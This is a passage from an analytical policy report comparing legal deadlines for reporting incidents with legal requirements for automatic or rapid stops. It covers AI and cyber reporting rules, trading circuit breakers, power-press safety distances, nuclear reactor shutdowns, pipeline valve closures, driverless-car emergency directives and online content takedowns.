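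The SEC's rule produces few reports for investors to use. In the two years after the SEC clarified the rule's scope in 2024, 29 companies disclosed a material incident under Item 1.05 and 50 disclosed incidents voluntarily, according to a law firm's count cited in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, argues that repeal would make the frequency and severity of incidents "invisible to the public".

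### What happens after the report arrives

In the EU, an authority that receives a report under Article 73 has seven days from receiving it to take "appropriate measures" under a 2019 regulation on product checks, according to the text on the European Commission's website. If a product presents a serious risk that no milder measure would remove, the authority must ensure that the company withdraws or recalls the product, or must prohibit its sale. If the risk is less serious, the authority may leave the product on the market.

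A provider that becomes aware of an incident on 1 March and uses its full 15 days reports on 16 March, and the authority then has until 23 March to act. The law therefore allows up to 22 days between awareness and official action, about 700 times as long as Knight Capital's unwanted trading lasted. A provider can use all 15 days only if it takes that long to find a likely link between its system and the harm.

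| Report | Longest time to report | Time for the authority to act | Longest total from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73: most serious incidents | 15 days | 7 days | 22 days |
| Article 73: death | 10 days | 7 days | 17 days |
| Article 73: critical-infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | 2 days | 7 days | 9 days |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | No fixed period | No fixed limit |
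| SB 53 (California): most critical safety incidents | 15 days | No fixed period | No fixed limit |
| NIS2 early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours where possible, for initial feedback only | 48 hours, if the authority meets its target |

If legislators cut the 15-day limit to 72 hours, the total would fall from 22 days to 10. A 24-hour limit would save only two more days, because the authority would still have seven days of its own. An incomplete first report might achieve more under the present law. Under Article 73, the authority's seven days run from the notification, and a provider may complete its report later. A provider that sends a short notice on day two would therefore seem to move the authority's deadline from day 22 to day nine.

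California sets no such deadline for officials. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but does not say how soon, although a California Legislature analysis of the bill says reporting should ensure that severe events "are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The law's reporting section does not let the office order a developer to halt or change a model, or even to answer follow-up questions. The office can pass the report to another agency, which may have powers of its own.

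It is risky to apply Kesari's result on notifying state regulators to California, because Kesari stresses regulators' role in investigating breaches and recovering damages for consumers, and the Office of Emergency Services has no comparable role under SB 53. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report behind the law, told CalMatters that the law's practical impact depends heavily on how the state implements and enforces it.

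SB 53 is better suited to collecting evidence for later rules. Singer and colleagues describe it as a response to a dilemma in which legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. Before the law took effect, only three of the 13 companies that Bommasani's group studied regularly reported incidents, so a legal duty could add a lot of information.

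That information may take more than a year to reach legislators. California's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the office's first summary for 1 January 2027 and another each year after. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2026 and reports it on the last permitted day, 4 January, the incident will miss the first summary. The next is due on 1 January 2028, 377 days after the discovery. The office could send the individual report to the legislature sooner, but it doesn't have to.

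The summaries may also contain little, because the break-ins of 2026 probably fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A broader definition would improve the statistics more than a shorter deadline would.

### The case against shorter limits

A company that has to report sooner will know less when it reports. Its first report may be incomplete or wrong, and in the United States a wrong public statement can lead to a lawsuit. According to freewritings.law, a legal blog, the banking groups that oppose the SEC's rule argue that incomplete early disclosures expose companies to class actions by investors.

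The reporting laws already address part of this objection by letting companies file a brief first notice and add to it later. An early report is useful as long as the authority treats it as provisional. The threat of lawsuits is mainly a problem for public filings that investors rely on.

Reporting can also take staff away from the response. In SIFMA's April 2026 letter, the banking groups warn that overlapping rules divert "finite resources away from proactive threat detection", particularly at smaller firms. The letter gives no figures for hours or costs, and this passage is mainly about an annual disclosure of how companies manage cyber risk, so it is weak evidence against a notice as short as California's.

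The burden is greater when one incident requires several reports. Bird & Bird notes that overlapping EU duties often require similar but not identical information. The EU's proposed single portal would reduce this duplication, but companies would not start using it until 18 months after the new rules enter into force, or 24 months if the system is not ready. Even if the rules entered into force on 1 January 2027, companies would not start using the portal until July 2028 at the earliest.

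The proposal to lengthen the GDPR limit would also require reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. Kesari's findings offer some support for dropping low-risk notices, but they concern American laws and are not evidence for or against the longer limit.

The strongest opposition is to public disclosure before a company has contained an attack. In their *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure Rule* (2025), the banking groups complain that companies have had to announce incidents that were still going on. They ask the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 on six grounds:

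- Public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure.
- The procedure for delaying disclosure is complex and narrow, and interferes with incident response and police investigations.
- Companies struggle to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones.
- Criminals use the rule to extort their victims.
- Early disclosure can worsen a company's insurance and liability problems.
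- The rule may discourage candid communication inside companies and routine sharing of information.

Dalton told American Banker that it "is a stretch" to call these filings a roadmap for attackers, because they do not have to reveal the weakness or the method of attack. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America, one of the petitioners, replied that the mere existence of a filing could prompt AI systems to scan the company for weaknesses.

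American Banker doubts this danger, citing official and industry assessments from 2024 and January 2025 that found AI had a limited effect on hacking. Those assessments are out of date, since AI agents broke into several real organisations in 2026. Dortch's scenario is therefore plausible, but a filing adds little to the danger if the company has fixed the vulnerability before it files.

Criminals have already tried to use the SEC's disclosure rule to pressure a victim into paying. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a company that sells lending software to banks, had not disclosed AlphV's own attack on it. The complaint had little legal basis. Companies did not have to comply with the rule, Item 1.05, until 18 December 2023, and even then the deadline would have depended on MeridianLink's own finding that the attack was material.

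A company that has already filed is safe from this particular threat, but filing can create a harder problem. Erez Liebermann, a former SEC enforcement official who now defends companies, told American Banker that attackers learn from the filing that their theft is material, which can strengthen their position in ransom talks. He is not neutral, since his firm has helped prepare a letter calling for the rule's repeal. His argument is still sound for public filings, but it doesn't apply to confidential reports, which attackers don't see. John Carlson of the American Bankers Association, another of the petitioners, accepts that banks should report to federal regulators because such a notification "is not public".

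## Which laws require a machine to stop within seconds?

Rules on share trading, factory machinery and nuclear reactors require machines to stop, or to block a harmful action, within seconds. Most of these rules specify a harm to prevent, such as a press closing on a worker's hand, rather than a limit in seconds, so engineers have to work out how fast the machine must respond.

### US brokers: blocking an order before it leaves

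In 2010 some trading programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. Some brokers let customers send such orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code without any checks, a practice known as "naked access". The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted Rule 15c3-5, gives an example in which a faulty program repeats an order for 300 shares at $20 and sends 120,000 orders, worth $720 million, in the two minutes before the broker notices.

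Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires automatic checks before an order leaves the firm. The broker's system must reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must count orders toward these limits when it sends them, not when they trade, because a fast program can build up large commitments before the first trade is confirmed. It may discount orders unlikely to lead to a trade if a reasonable model supports the discount.

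The rule contains no number of seconds. How long a fault can run depends on the limit and on how fast the program trades:

time until the block = limit ÷ value of orders per second

The program in the SEC's example sends $6 million of orders a second. A limit of $2 million would stop it after a third of a second, while a limit of $60 million would let it run for ten seconds. The broker chooses the limit, but must base it on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and document the decision. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

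Brokers don't always choose reasonable limits or check every order. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trading happened a year after the rule's compliance date. *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that had no reasonable order limits, left whole types of order out of their price checks, or relied on a vendor's tool without understanding how it worked.

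The checks have drawbacks even when they work. Brokers warned the SEC that a test for duplicates would sometimes reject genuine orders, and the agency let them adjust the test to each customer's habits. The SEC also accepted that small brokers would lose the speed advantage they had gained from unfiltered access, but judged that protection against disorderly markets justified this loss.

### The EU's kill function and five-second alerts

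Since January 2018, Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) has required EU investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest.

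The kill function can't reverse a completed trade. If a faulty program buys at whatever price is on offer, each order becomes a trade almost at once, so there may be little left to cancel. The firm then needs to stop the program itself. Article 14 requires the firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to test its arrangements for doing so every year.

Unlike both of these steps, the controls in Article 15 cannot wait for a human decision. A firm's system must automatically block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages it sends. It must also count how often a strategy has run. After a number of repeated executions that the firm sets in advance, the trading system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

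The regulation's only limit in seconds is in Article 16, which requires monitoring systems to produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", and the preamble softens this further by allowing for "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure". The regulation therefore sets no fixed deadline for deciding to halt a program or for halting it. If an alert came after five seconds and a trader needed two more minutes to understand it and halt the program, 125 seconds would have passed. At the rate in the SEC's example, the program would send $750 million of orders in that time, unless an Article 15 block stopped it first.

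A separate article, Article 18, requires a firm to promptly tell the authority about material breaches of its physical or electronic security and to file an incident report. The regulation does not require the firm to wait for the authority before it cancels orders.

After a flash crash in Nordic share markets in 2022, national regulators examined how firms had set up their controls. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, most firms had the controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can dismiss. Firms must have hard blocks, and a block that the trading desk can lift on its own doesn't count as one.

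The Nordic crash of 2 May 2022 began when a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed warnings about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

ESMA also expects firms to check the running total when an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, because each small order can look harmless even when the algorithm is stuck in a loop. The briefing is not binding. It notes that the AI Act does not currently list AI-based trading as a high-risk use, so the requirement for automatic stops on AI trading systems in the EU comes from financial law.

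### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known automatic stop in finance is a five-second trading pause. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager was using a program to sell E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

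High-frequency traders absorbed the selling for about nine minutes, then sold heavily over the next three. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The selling pushed the index down about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

At 2:45:28, a CME system called Stop Logic halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. It does this automatically when the next trades would move the price too far. According to the official account summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased in part, buying interest grew, and prices steadied and then recovered, first for the E-Mini and then for a large fund that tracks the same index. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

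The official report, which staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published in September 2010, gives the pause some credit, concluding that a halt can allow traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. But the report describes a sequence of events and doesn't estimate how prices would have moved without the pause. Buyers might have returned anyway, though the timing makes it likely that the pause helped.

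A committee that advised the two agencies also thought the pause had worked well. But it warned that five seconds might be too short if major news were moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In 2010 traders were reacting mostly to one another, and a few seconds were enough to break the cycle.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and a second crisis began in them at about 2:45. Buyers withdrew, and some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, PLANSPONSOR reports.

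Another automatic control may have made the fall in prices worse. Euromoney's *FX comment* discusses this hypothesis, which comes from the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The New York Stock Exchange was the only exchange to slow trading in shares whose prices were moving fast. This might have calmed prices if all trading had taken place there, but by 2010 much of it took place elsewhere, so sellers could send their orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers.

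### Limit up-limit down

Regulators responded to the flash crash of May 2010 with trading pauses that apply on every exchange at once. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). The halt came after the extreme trade, so a single typing error could trigger it.

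The limit up-limit down plan, which began replacing this rule in 2013, prevents extreme trades by barring any trade outside a price band. Exchanges calculate the band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares priced above $3, the band is normally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes.

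If a large company's shares have an average price of $100, the plan immediately blocks trades below $95. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $95, buyers have 15 seconds to take up those shares before trading stops everywhere. This delay keeps brief disturbances from halting trading.

They do not filter out enough when markets are turbulent. On 24 August 2015, the plan triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders normally price such a fund from the shares it holds, which is hard when trading in many of those shares has stopped or not yet begun. The pauses were meant to steady prices but made some funds harder to price, and the exchanges later revised the plan.

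Derivatives exchanges still run their own stops. The German exchange Eurex compares the price of each potential trade with recent prices over a short and a long period, according to its *Emergencies & safeguards*. CME's current system, Velocity Logic, stops a price from moving "too far, too fast", according to Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025).

When share-index futures fell sharply in December 2018, CME imposed several ten-second pauses. During each pause, it accepted orders with a price limit but rejected orders to trade at any price, so some traders' programs lost parts of larger orders (investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018)). CME, assessing its own system, said the pauses had prevented even harder moves.

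### Power presses: buying time with distance

A mechanical power press stamps metal parts with a force that can crush or sever a hand. The US rule for these machines, 29 CFR 1910.217, allows an employer to protect the operator with a sensing device, typically a curtain of light beams in front of the die. When a hand breaks a beam, the press must stop before the hand arrives. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace-safety agency, gives the formula:

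safety distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time of the press

The constant is an assumed hand speed. If a press takes 0.25 seconds to stop, the light curtain must be more than 15.75 inches from the danger point. If the brake wears and the stopping time rises to 0.30 seconds, the minimum distance becomes 18.9 inches, and the employer has to move the curtain back by more than three inches or repair the brake.

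The formula sets no maximum stopping time. The law requires the press to stop before a hand can reach it, and an employer can meet that requirement with better brakes or by placing the curtain farther away. A press that takes a full second to stop would need the curtain more than 63 inches away, which is farther than most people can reach.

Some presses cannot stop once a stroke has begun, because their clutch stays engaged for a full turn of the crankshaft. The rule doesn't allow light curtains as the safeguard on these machines. If the operator starts such a press with two hand controls, the employer calculates how far away the controls must be from the time the die takes to close, instead of the stopping time. If the die closes in half a second, the controls must be more than 31.5 inches away from it, so that the stroke ends before a hand can reach the die.

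The result depends on an honest measurement. Employers measure the stopping time at about 90 degrees of crankshaft rotation, with the die on its way down. OSHA's more detailed instructions, which J. J. Keller reproduces, require the heaviest die that the employer plans to use and the longest of several measurements. They apply to presses on which the sensor also starts the stroke, and the formula for those machines counts every delay:

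safety distance = 63 × (Ts + Tp + Tr + 2Tm) + Dp

This formula has separate terms for execution, detection and decision. Ts is the press's stopping time, Tp is the sensor's response time, and Tr is the response time of the controls between them. Tm is the extra stopping time that the press's brake monitor tolerates, and Dp allows for how far a hand can pass into the light curtain before the sensor reacts. If the four times are 0.25, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 seconds and Dp is 3 inches, the distance is 23.16 inches, almost 50% more than the simple formula gives.

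The rule also covers failure of the stopping mechanism. The text published by OSHA requires friction brakes that engage by themselves and need outside power to release, so a power cut stops the press. Where operators put their hands near the die, a brake monitor must check stopping performance on every stroke and block the next one if the brake has become too slow for the safety distance in use. The rule excludes several kinds of machine, including hydraulic presses and forging hammers.

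The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) limits the stopping distance of calenders, machines that press rubber or plastic into sheets between heavy rollers. The distance in inches can be no more than 1¾% of the rollers' surface speed in feet per minute, so a roller moving at 200 feet per minute must stop within 3.5 inches. If it slows at a steady rate, that takes about 0.18 seconds. The time is the same at other speeds up to 250 feet per minute, because the permitted distance grows in proportion to the speed. Above that, the rule allows longer distances, which engineers determine case by case.

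ISO 13855, an international standard that manufacturers use to show compliance with EU machinery law, has a similar formula. It multiplies an approach speed by the overall response time and adds an allowance for how far a person can reach past the sensor. For hands near a light curtain, the standard assumes a speed of 2,000 millimetres per second, so a response time of 0.25 seconds gives a distance of 500 millimetres, or 19.7 inches, before the allowance. For longer distances it uses 1,600 millimetres per second, almost exactly the American figure of 63 inches per second.

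Strict safety rules can also keep a useful method out of factories. In 1988 OSHA allowed the sensor to start the press as soon as the operator's hands had left the danger area, but only if an approved outside body had validated the installation. No organisation took on the validation work. OSHA (2004) reviewed the standard and devoted a chapter to why nobody had implemented it.

Injury reports have separate, much longer deadlines. An employer must tell OSHA about an amputation within 24 hours and send a further report on a press injury within 30 days. The 24-hour limit is 345,600 times as long as the 0.25 seconds in the example.

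### Nuclear reactors: seconds to shut down, minutes to notify

A commercial nuclear reactor in the United States must have a protection system that shuts it down without waiting for an operator. Instruments track conditions such as neutron levels, pressure, temperature and coolant flow. If a reading crosses its limit, the system releases or drives control rods into the core, which typically ends the chain reaction within about two to four seconds. Many designs require two of four instruments to agree, so that one broken sensor does not cause or prevent a shutdown.

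The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) general regulations require trip settings that trigger automatic action early enough to correct a problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit, but they don't set one shutdown time for all reactors. Each plant's licence contains its own settings and test requirements, such as how fast the control rods must drop.

The NRC's emergency-planning rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require the operator to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after instruments show that conditions have crossed an emergency threshold. The operator must then be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration.

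A different section of the federal code, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, requires the operator to notify the NRC immediately after notifying the local authorities, and no later than one hour after the declaration. An operator that used each period in full would notify local officials 30 minutes after the first clear readings and the NRC after 75 minutes. If the rods shut the reactor down in four seconds, the 15-minute notice period is 225 times as long as the shutdown, and the one-hour period is 900 times as long.

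These notices can still prevent harm, unlike many of the reports that AI and cybersecurity laws require. Radioactive material may take hours to escape, which gives officials time to tell people to stay indoors or leave. Most automatic shutdowns are not emergencies, so the operator normally has four hours to telephone the NRC and 60 days to send a written report. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) extended the deadline for the written report from 30 days to 60.

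Automatic shutdown has failed in practice. On 25 February 1983, instruments at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey signaled a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The same fault had occurred three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had triggered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment. In 1984, the NRC adopted a rule requiring backup equipment for such failures, which remains in the code as section 50.62, according to Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 50*.

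Even a successful shutdown may not prevent an accident. When the earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. Their fuel kept producing heat, as it does for days after the chain reaction ends, and melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Unnecessary shutdowns also cost money, since a large plant may not generate electricity again for a day or more.

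### A measurable trigger and a separate report

Each rule in the table has a trigger that a machine can measure and a stop or block that needs no human decision. The duty to report is separate and starts later.

| Rule | Trigger | Automatic action | Speed | Separate report | Known failure or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule (US) | Order would exceed a preset limit or looks mistaken | System rejects the order | Before the order leaves | None in the rule itself | Badly set limits; rejected genuine orders |
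| Regulation 2017/589 (EU) | Order outside set limits, or too many repeats | System blocks the order or switches off | Before the order leaves; alerts within 5 seconds | Security breaches, promptly | Traders dismiss warnings |
| Limit up-limit down (US) | Price reaches the edge of its band | Exchanges block trades outside it, then pause | At once; pause after 15 seconds | None in the plan itself | 1,278 pauses in one day |
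| Power-press rule (US) | Hand breaks a light beam | Brake stops the press | Before the hand arrives | 24 hours for an amputation; 30 days for a press injury | A useful method went unused |
| Reactor protection (US) | Reading crosses its limit | Rods enter the core | About 2 to 4 seconds | 15 minutes, 1 hour or 4 hours | Breakers stuck at Salem |

Some triggers indicate harm more reliably than others. A hand in a light beam is almost always a reason to stop a press. A 5% fall in a share price may be an error or a correct response to bad news, so a trading halt will sometimes interrupt a market that is working properly. Requiring a stop within seconds therefore causes more false halts when the trigger is less reliable.

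Regulators have limited the disruption from stopping a machine by making the first stop small and easy to reverse. A broker's system rejects one order, and CME's pause in 2010 lasted five seconds. The EU's execution throttle is stricter because it disables the trading system until a person decides the system can safely restart.

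## Which laws give people minutes or hours to stop a harm?

Automatic stops suit dangers that a sensor can recognise, such as a hand in a press. The law allows more time when a person first has to judge whether something is wrong. In the United States, a pipeline operator has 30 minutes to close its valves after identifying a rupture. A driverless-car company in California has two minutes to act on an order to clear an area. Online platforms have one hour to remove terrorist material in the EU, and 48 hours in the United States to remove intimate images posted without consent.

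### San Bruno: 95 minutes of burning gas

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst in San Bruno, California. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, PG&E estimated that 47.6 million cubic feet of gas escaped. That is an average of about 500,000 cubic feet a minute.

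The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), gives the timeline in PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2022), the document that adopted its valve rule:

- 6:11 p.m.: The pipeline bursts. Someone calls the emergency number within a minute.
- 7:20 p.m.: A crew reaches the first valve.
- 7:25 p.m.: PG&E confirms that one of its gas transmission lines has failed.
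- 7:46 p.m.: PG&E has closed enough valves to cut off the ruptured section.

The fire department had set up a command post within ten minutes, according to the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, but it could not stop the fire while gas was feeding it. The line had no automatic or remotely controlled valves. The NTSB concluded that the lack of these valves, together with PG&E's flawed emergency procedures and slow response, made the accident more severe.

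Experts disagreed about how much a faster response would have helped. Five years before the NTSB's hearing on the accident, a PG&E engineer had written that how long the gas burns has almost no effect on people's safety or damage to buildings. He relied on an industry finding that most of the damage occurs in the first 30 seconds, LAist reported. An NTSB investigator confronted him with a federal report's conclusion that the disruption in a heavily populated area grows in direct proportion to the length of the fire. Both can be partly right, because no valve closes fast enough to save people beside the initial blast, but houses farther away may catch fire much later.

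### When the 30 minutes begin

Under the 2022 rule, an operator must close the necessary valves "as soon as practicable but within 30 minutes of rupture identification". The limit is in 49 CFR 192.636 for gas and 195.419 for oil and other hazardous liquids. It applies to most onshore pipelines at least six inches wide that operators installed or entirely replaced after 10 April 2023. Operators normally have to fit valves that close automatically or by remote control.

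The rule distinguishes between a warning and an identification. A "notification of potential rupture" is the moment the operator first observes or hears of a warning sign, such as:

- an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes, unless the operator has documented a need for a higher threshold
- an unexplained change in flow or in instrument readings that may indicate such a loss
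- a fire, an explosion or a rapid release of a large volume of gas or liquid close to the pipeline

The operator must then call the local emergency centre immediately and find out whether the pipeline has ruptured. It identifies a rupture by following its own written procedures, which must specify the information and criteria that staff use. On pipelines subject to the valve requirements, those procedures must lead to identification "as soon as practicable", with no fixed time limit. The 30-minute limit starts only once the operator has identified the rupture.

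Under this definition, whether PG&E would have met the 30-minute limit at San Bruno depends on when it identified the rupture. If it did so at 7:25, it cut off the gas 21 minutes later, nine minutes within the limit. The 74 minutes before 7:25 might have breached the duty to identify a rupture as soon as practicable, but a regulator would have had to argue that. Elsewhere in the same document, PHMSA writes that the company's monitoring systems had effectively identified the rupture and that PG&E took another 95 minutes to isolate it. On that reading, PG&E would have missed the limit by 65 minutes.

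An oil spill near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010 is a clearer case. The pipeline operator, Enbridge, took 18 hours after the first control-room alarms to confirm a rupture, then immediately closed its remotely controlled valves. About 800,000 gallons of crude oil escaped, causing roughly $1 billion in damage. Enbridge would still have met a 30-minute limit for closing the valves if the clock started when it identified the rupture.

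The uncapped period is also when a pipeline usually leaks fastest. Before the operator detects a rupture, pumps keep running and valves stay open, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024). After the valves close, the release continues until the section between them empties. By the study's figures, eight miles of 24-inch pipe at 500 pounds per square inch hold about four million cubic feet of gas.

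Operators must separately notify the National Response Center, a federal hotline for spills and similar emergencies, within one hour of confirming a reportable accident. A written report is due within 30 days. If an operator confirms a rupture at 3:00, it must close the valves by 3:30 and notify the center by 4:00. PHMSA has proposed changing how operators calculate property damage when deciding whether an accident is reportable, which would affect how many accidents require this notice.

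### How PHMSA arrived at 30 minutes

In 2020 PHMSA proposed a limit of 40 minutes for closing the valves and asked for comments on a separate limit of ten minutes for identifying a rupture. The Pipeline Safety Trust, a watchdog group, objected that PHMSA had not justified the 40 minutes and pointed out that some operators' own spill plans assumed they could isolate a failure within 15 minutes. The NTSB also thought 40 minutes was longer than remote or automatic valves should need.

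Industry groups objected mainly to the ten-minute limit. INGAA, which represents gas pipeline companies, asked PHMSA to drop it, arguing that the 40-minute limit was enough to ensure safety and that rushed decisions would interrupt customers' gas supply. Northern Natural Gas wanted 60 minutes for identification and closure together, because a mistaken shutdown in its states could leave homes without heat and power stations without fuel. INGAA and its allies also noted that operators had taken more than 40 minutes to respond to almost 60% of reportable ruptures between 2010 and 2019. Those operators were using their existing equipment, much of it manual, so the figure is weak evidence of what new valves can do.

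Two advisory committees, with equal numbers of members from government, industry and the public, unanimously recommended a compromise in which PHMSA would cut the closing time to 30 minutes and drop the ten-minute limit for identifying a rupture. PHMSA agreed, although it believed that operators could meet that limit with existing technology. It also considered counting the 30 minutes from the first warning, but decided against this to avoid delaying a rule that had already taken more than a decade, and it may return to the idea.

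The compromise weakened the rule in one respect. The original proposal would have required the operator to close the valves within 50 minutes of the first warning, even if the two periods ran one after the other. The final rule has a shorter limit but no maximum for the whole response.

The National Academies report that PHMSA chose 30 minutes because it was practical to measure. PHMSA could have based the limit on the speed of harm instead. A study it had commissioned found that automatic and remotely controlled valves on oil and other liquid pipelines can effectively limit fire damage from some ruptures if the operator isolates the damaged section within 15 minutes of the break. PHMSA used the study in writing the rule, but the rule's limit is twice as long and starts after the break.

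Closing a valve can also cause harm, for example if a hospital depends on the pipeline. An operator may leave a valve open for longer if it has agreed on the plan with emergency services and submitted it to PHMSA in advance. PHMSA refused to let operators and firefighters wait until an accident to make this choice, because discussing it then could delay the shutdown.

### Old pipelines and the limits of the rule

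The NTSB criticised the rule for not requiring operators to fit these valves on existing pipelines. According to the National Academies, federal law may prevent PHMSA from applying new installation standards to existing pipelines. Nine of the ten members of the study committee also opposed a general requirement because the costs and benefits differ so much from site to site. They preferred to improve the risk assessments that operators already have to make. The tenth member doubted that better assessments would lead operators to make decisions in the public interest.

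Most emergency shutdowns on older lines still depend on someone driving to a valve. Operators used manual valves in about 83% of the gas transmission incidents in populated areas between 2010 and 2022 for which they reported the valve type. The incidents with manual valves released about 15 times as much gas as those with automatic valves and 113 times as much as those with remotely controlled valves. This comparison is weak because it includes only five incidents with automatic valves and four with remotely controlled ones.

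In April 2026, PHMSA proposed changing the deadline for making new valves operational (PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety*). Operators would have 90 days instead of 14 after putting a pipeline into service, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Valves Get Extra Breather Time* (2026). During the extra 76 days, a new pipeline could carry gas without a working rupture valve.

### California's driverless cars: 30 seconds and two minutes

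A driverless car can block an ambulance without hitting anyone. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* links to footage of a Waymo car blocking emergency vehicles in Austin, Texas, after a gunman killed three people outside a bar. California had already passed a law on such situations, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) implemented it through rules that took effect on 1 July 2026.

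Autonomous vehicle companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Answering a call does not itself move the car. Local emergency officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing directive, an electronic message that marks an area as closed or restricted.

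Press accounts differ on what a company must do within the next two minutes. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes a duty to clear vehicles from the area, but according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The difference matters if a fire engine has boxed a car in, because the company could send the instruction in time but the car could not leave. On a clear road at 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, enough to get out of a closure of a few blocks.

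If a company's cars violate the restriction, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit. The company must give the DMV details of any incident involving its cars within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the DMV marks a serious case for priority review. The 72-hour limit is 2,160 times as long as the two minutes allowed for responding to an emergency message.

### Terrorist content in the EU: one hour

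In the EU, a national authority can order a website or other hosting service to remove terrorist content or block access to it in all member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) requires the host to comply as soon as possible and within one hour of receiving the order. Before an authority's first order to a host, it must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours ahead, so removal may take much longer in that case.

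The one-hour limit comes from the European Commission's statement, in a 2018 recommendation, that terrorist content is typically most harmful in its first hour online. But the hour starts when the host receives the order, not when someone posts the material. If a user uploads a video at noon, the police find it at 15:00 and the order arrives at 17:00, the host can remove the video at 18:00 and still comply, although it has been online for six hours.

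The regulation has applied since 7 June 2022. By the end of 2023, 23 member states had appointed authorities to issue orders, and those authorities had issued about 350, according to Pingen's *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (2024). That is fewer than 20 a month across the EU. The count doesn't show how many hosts met the one-hour limit. The figures come from the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024), which was more than eight months late, as the digital-rights network EDRi (2024) noted.

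### Intimate images in the United States: 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images, including AI-made ones, published without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this part of the law. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

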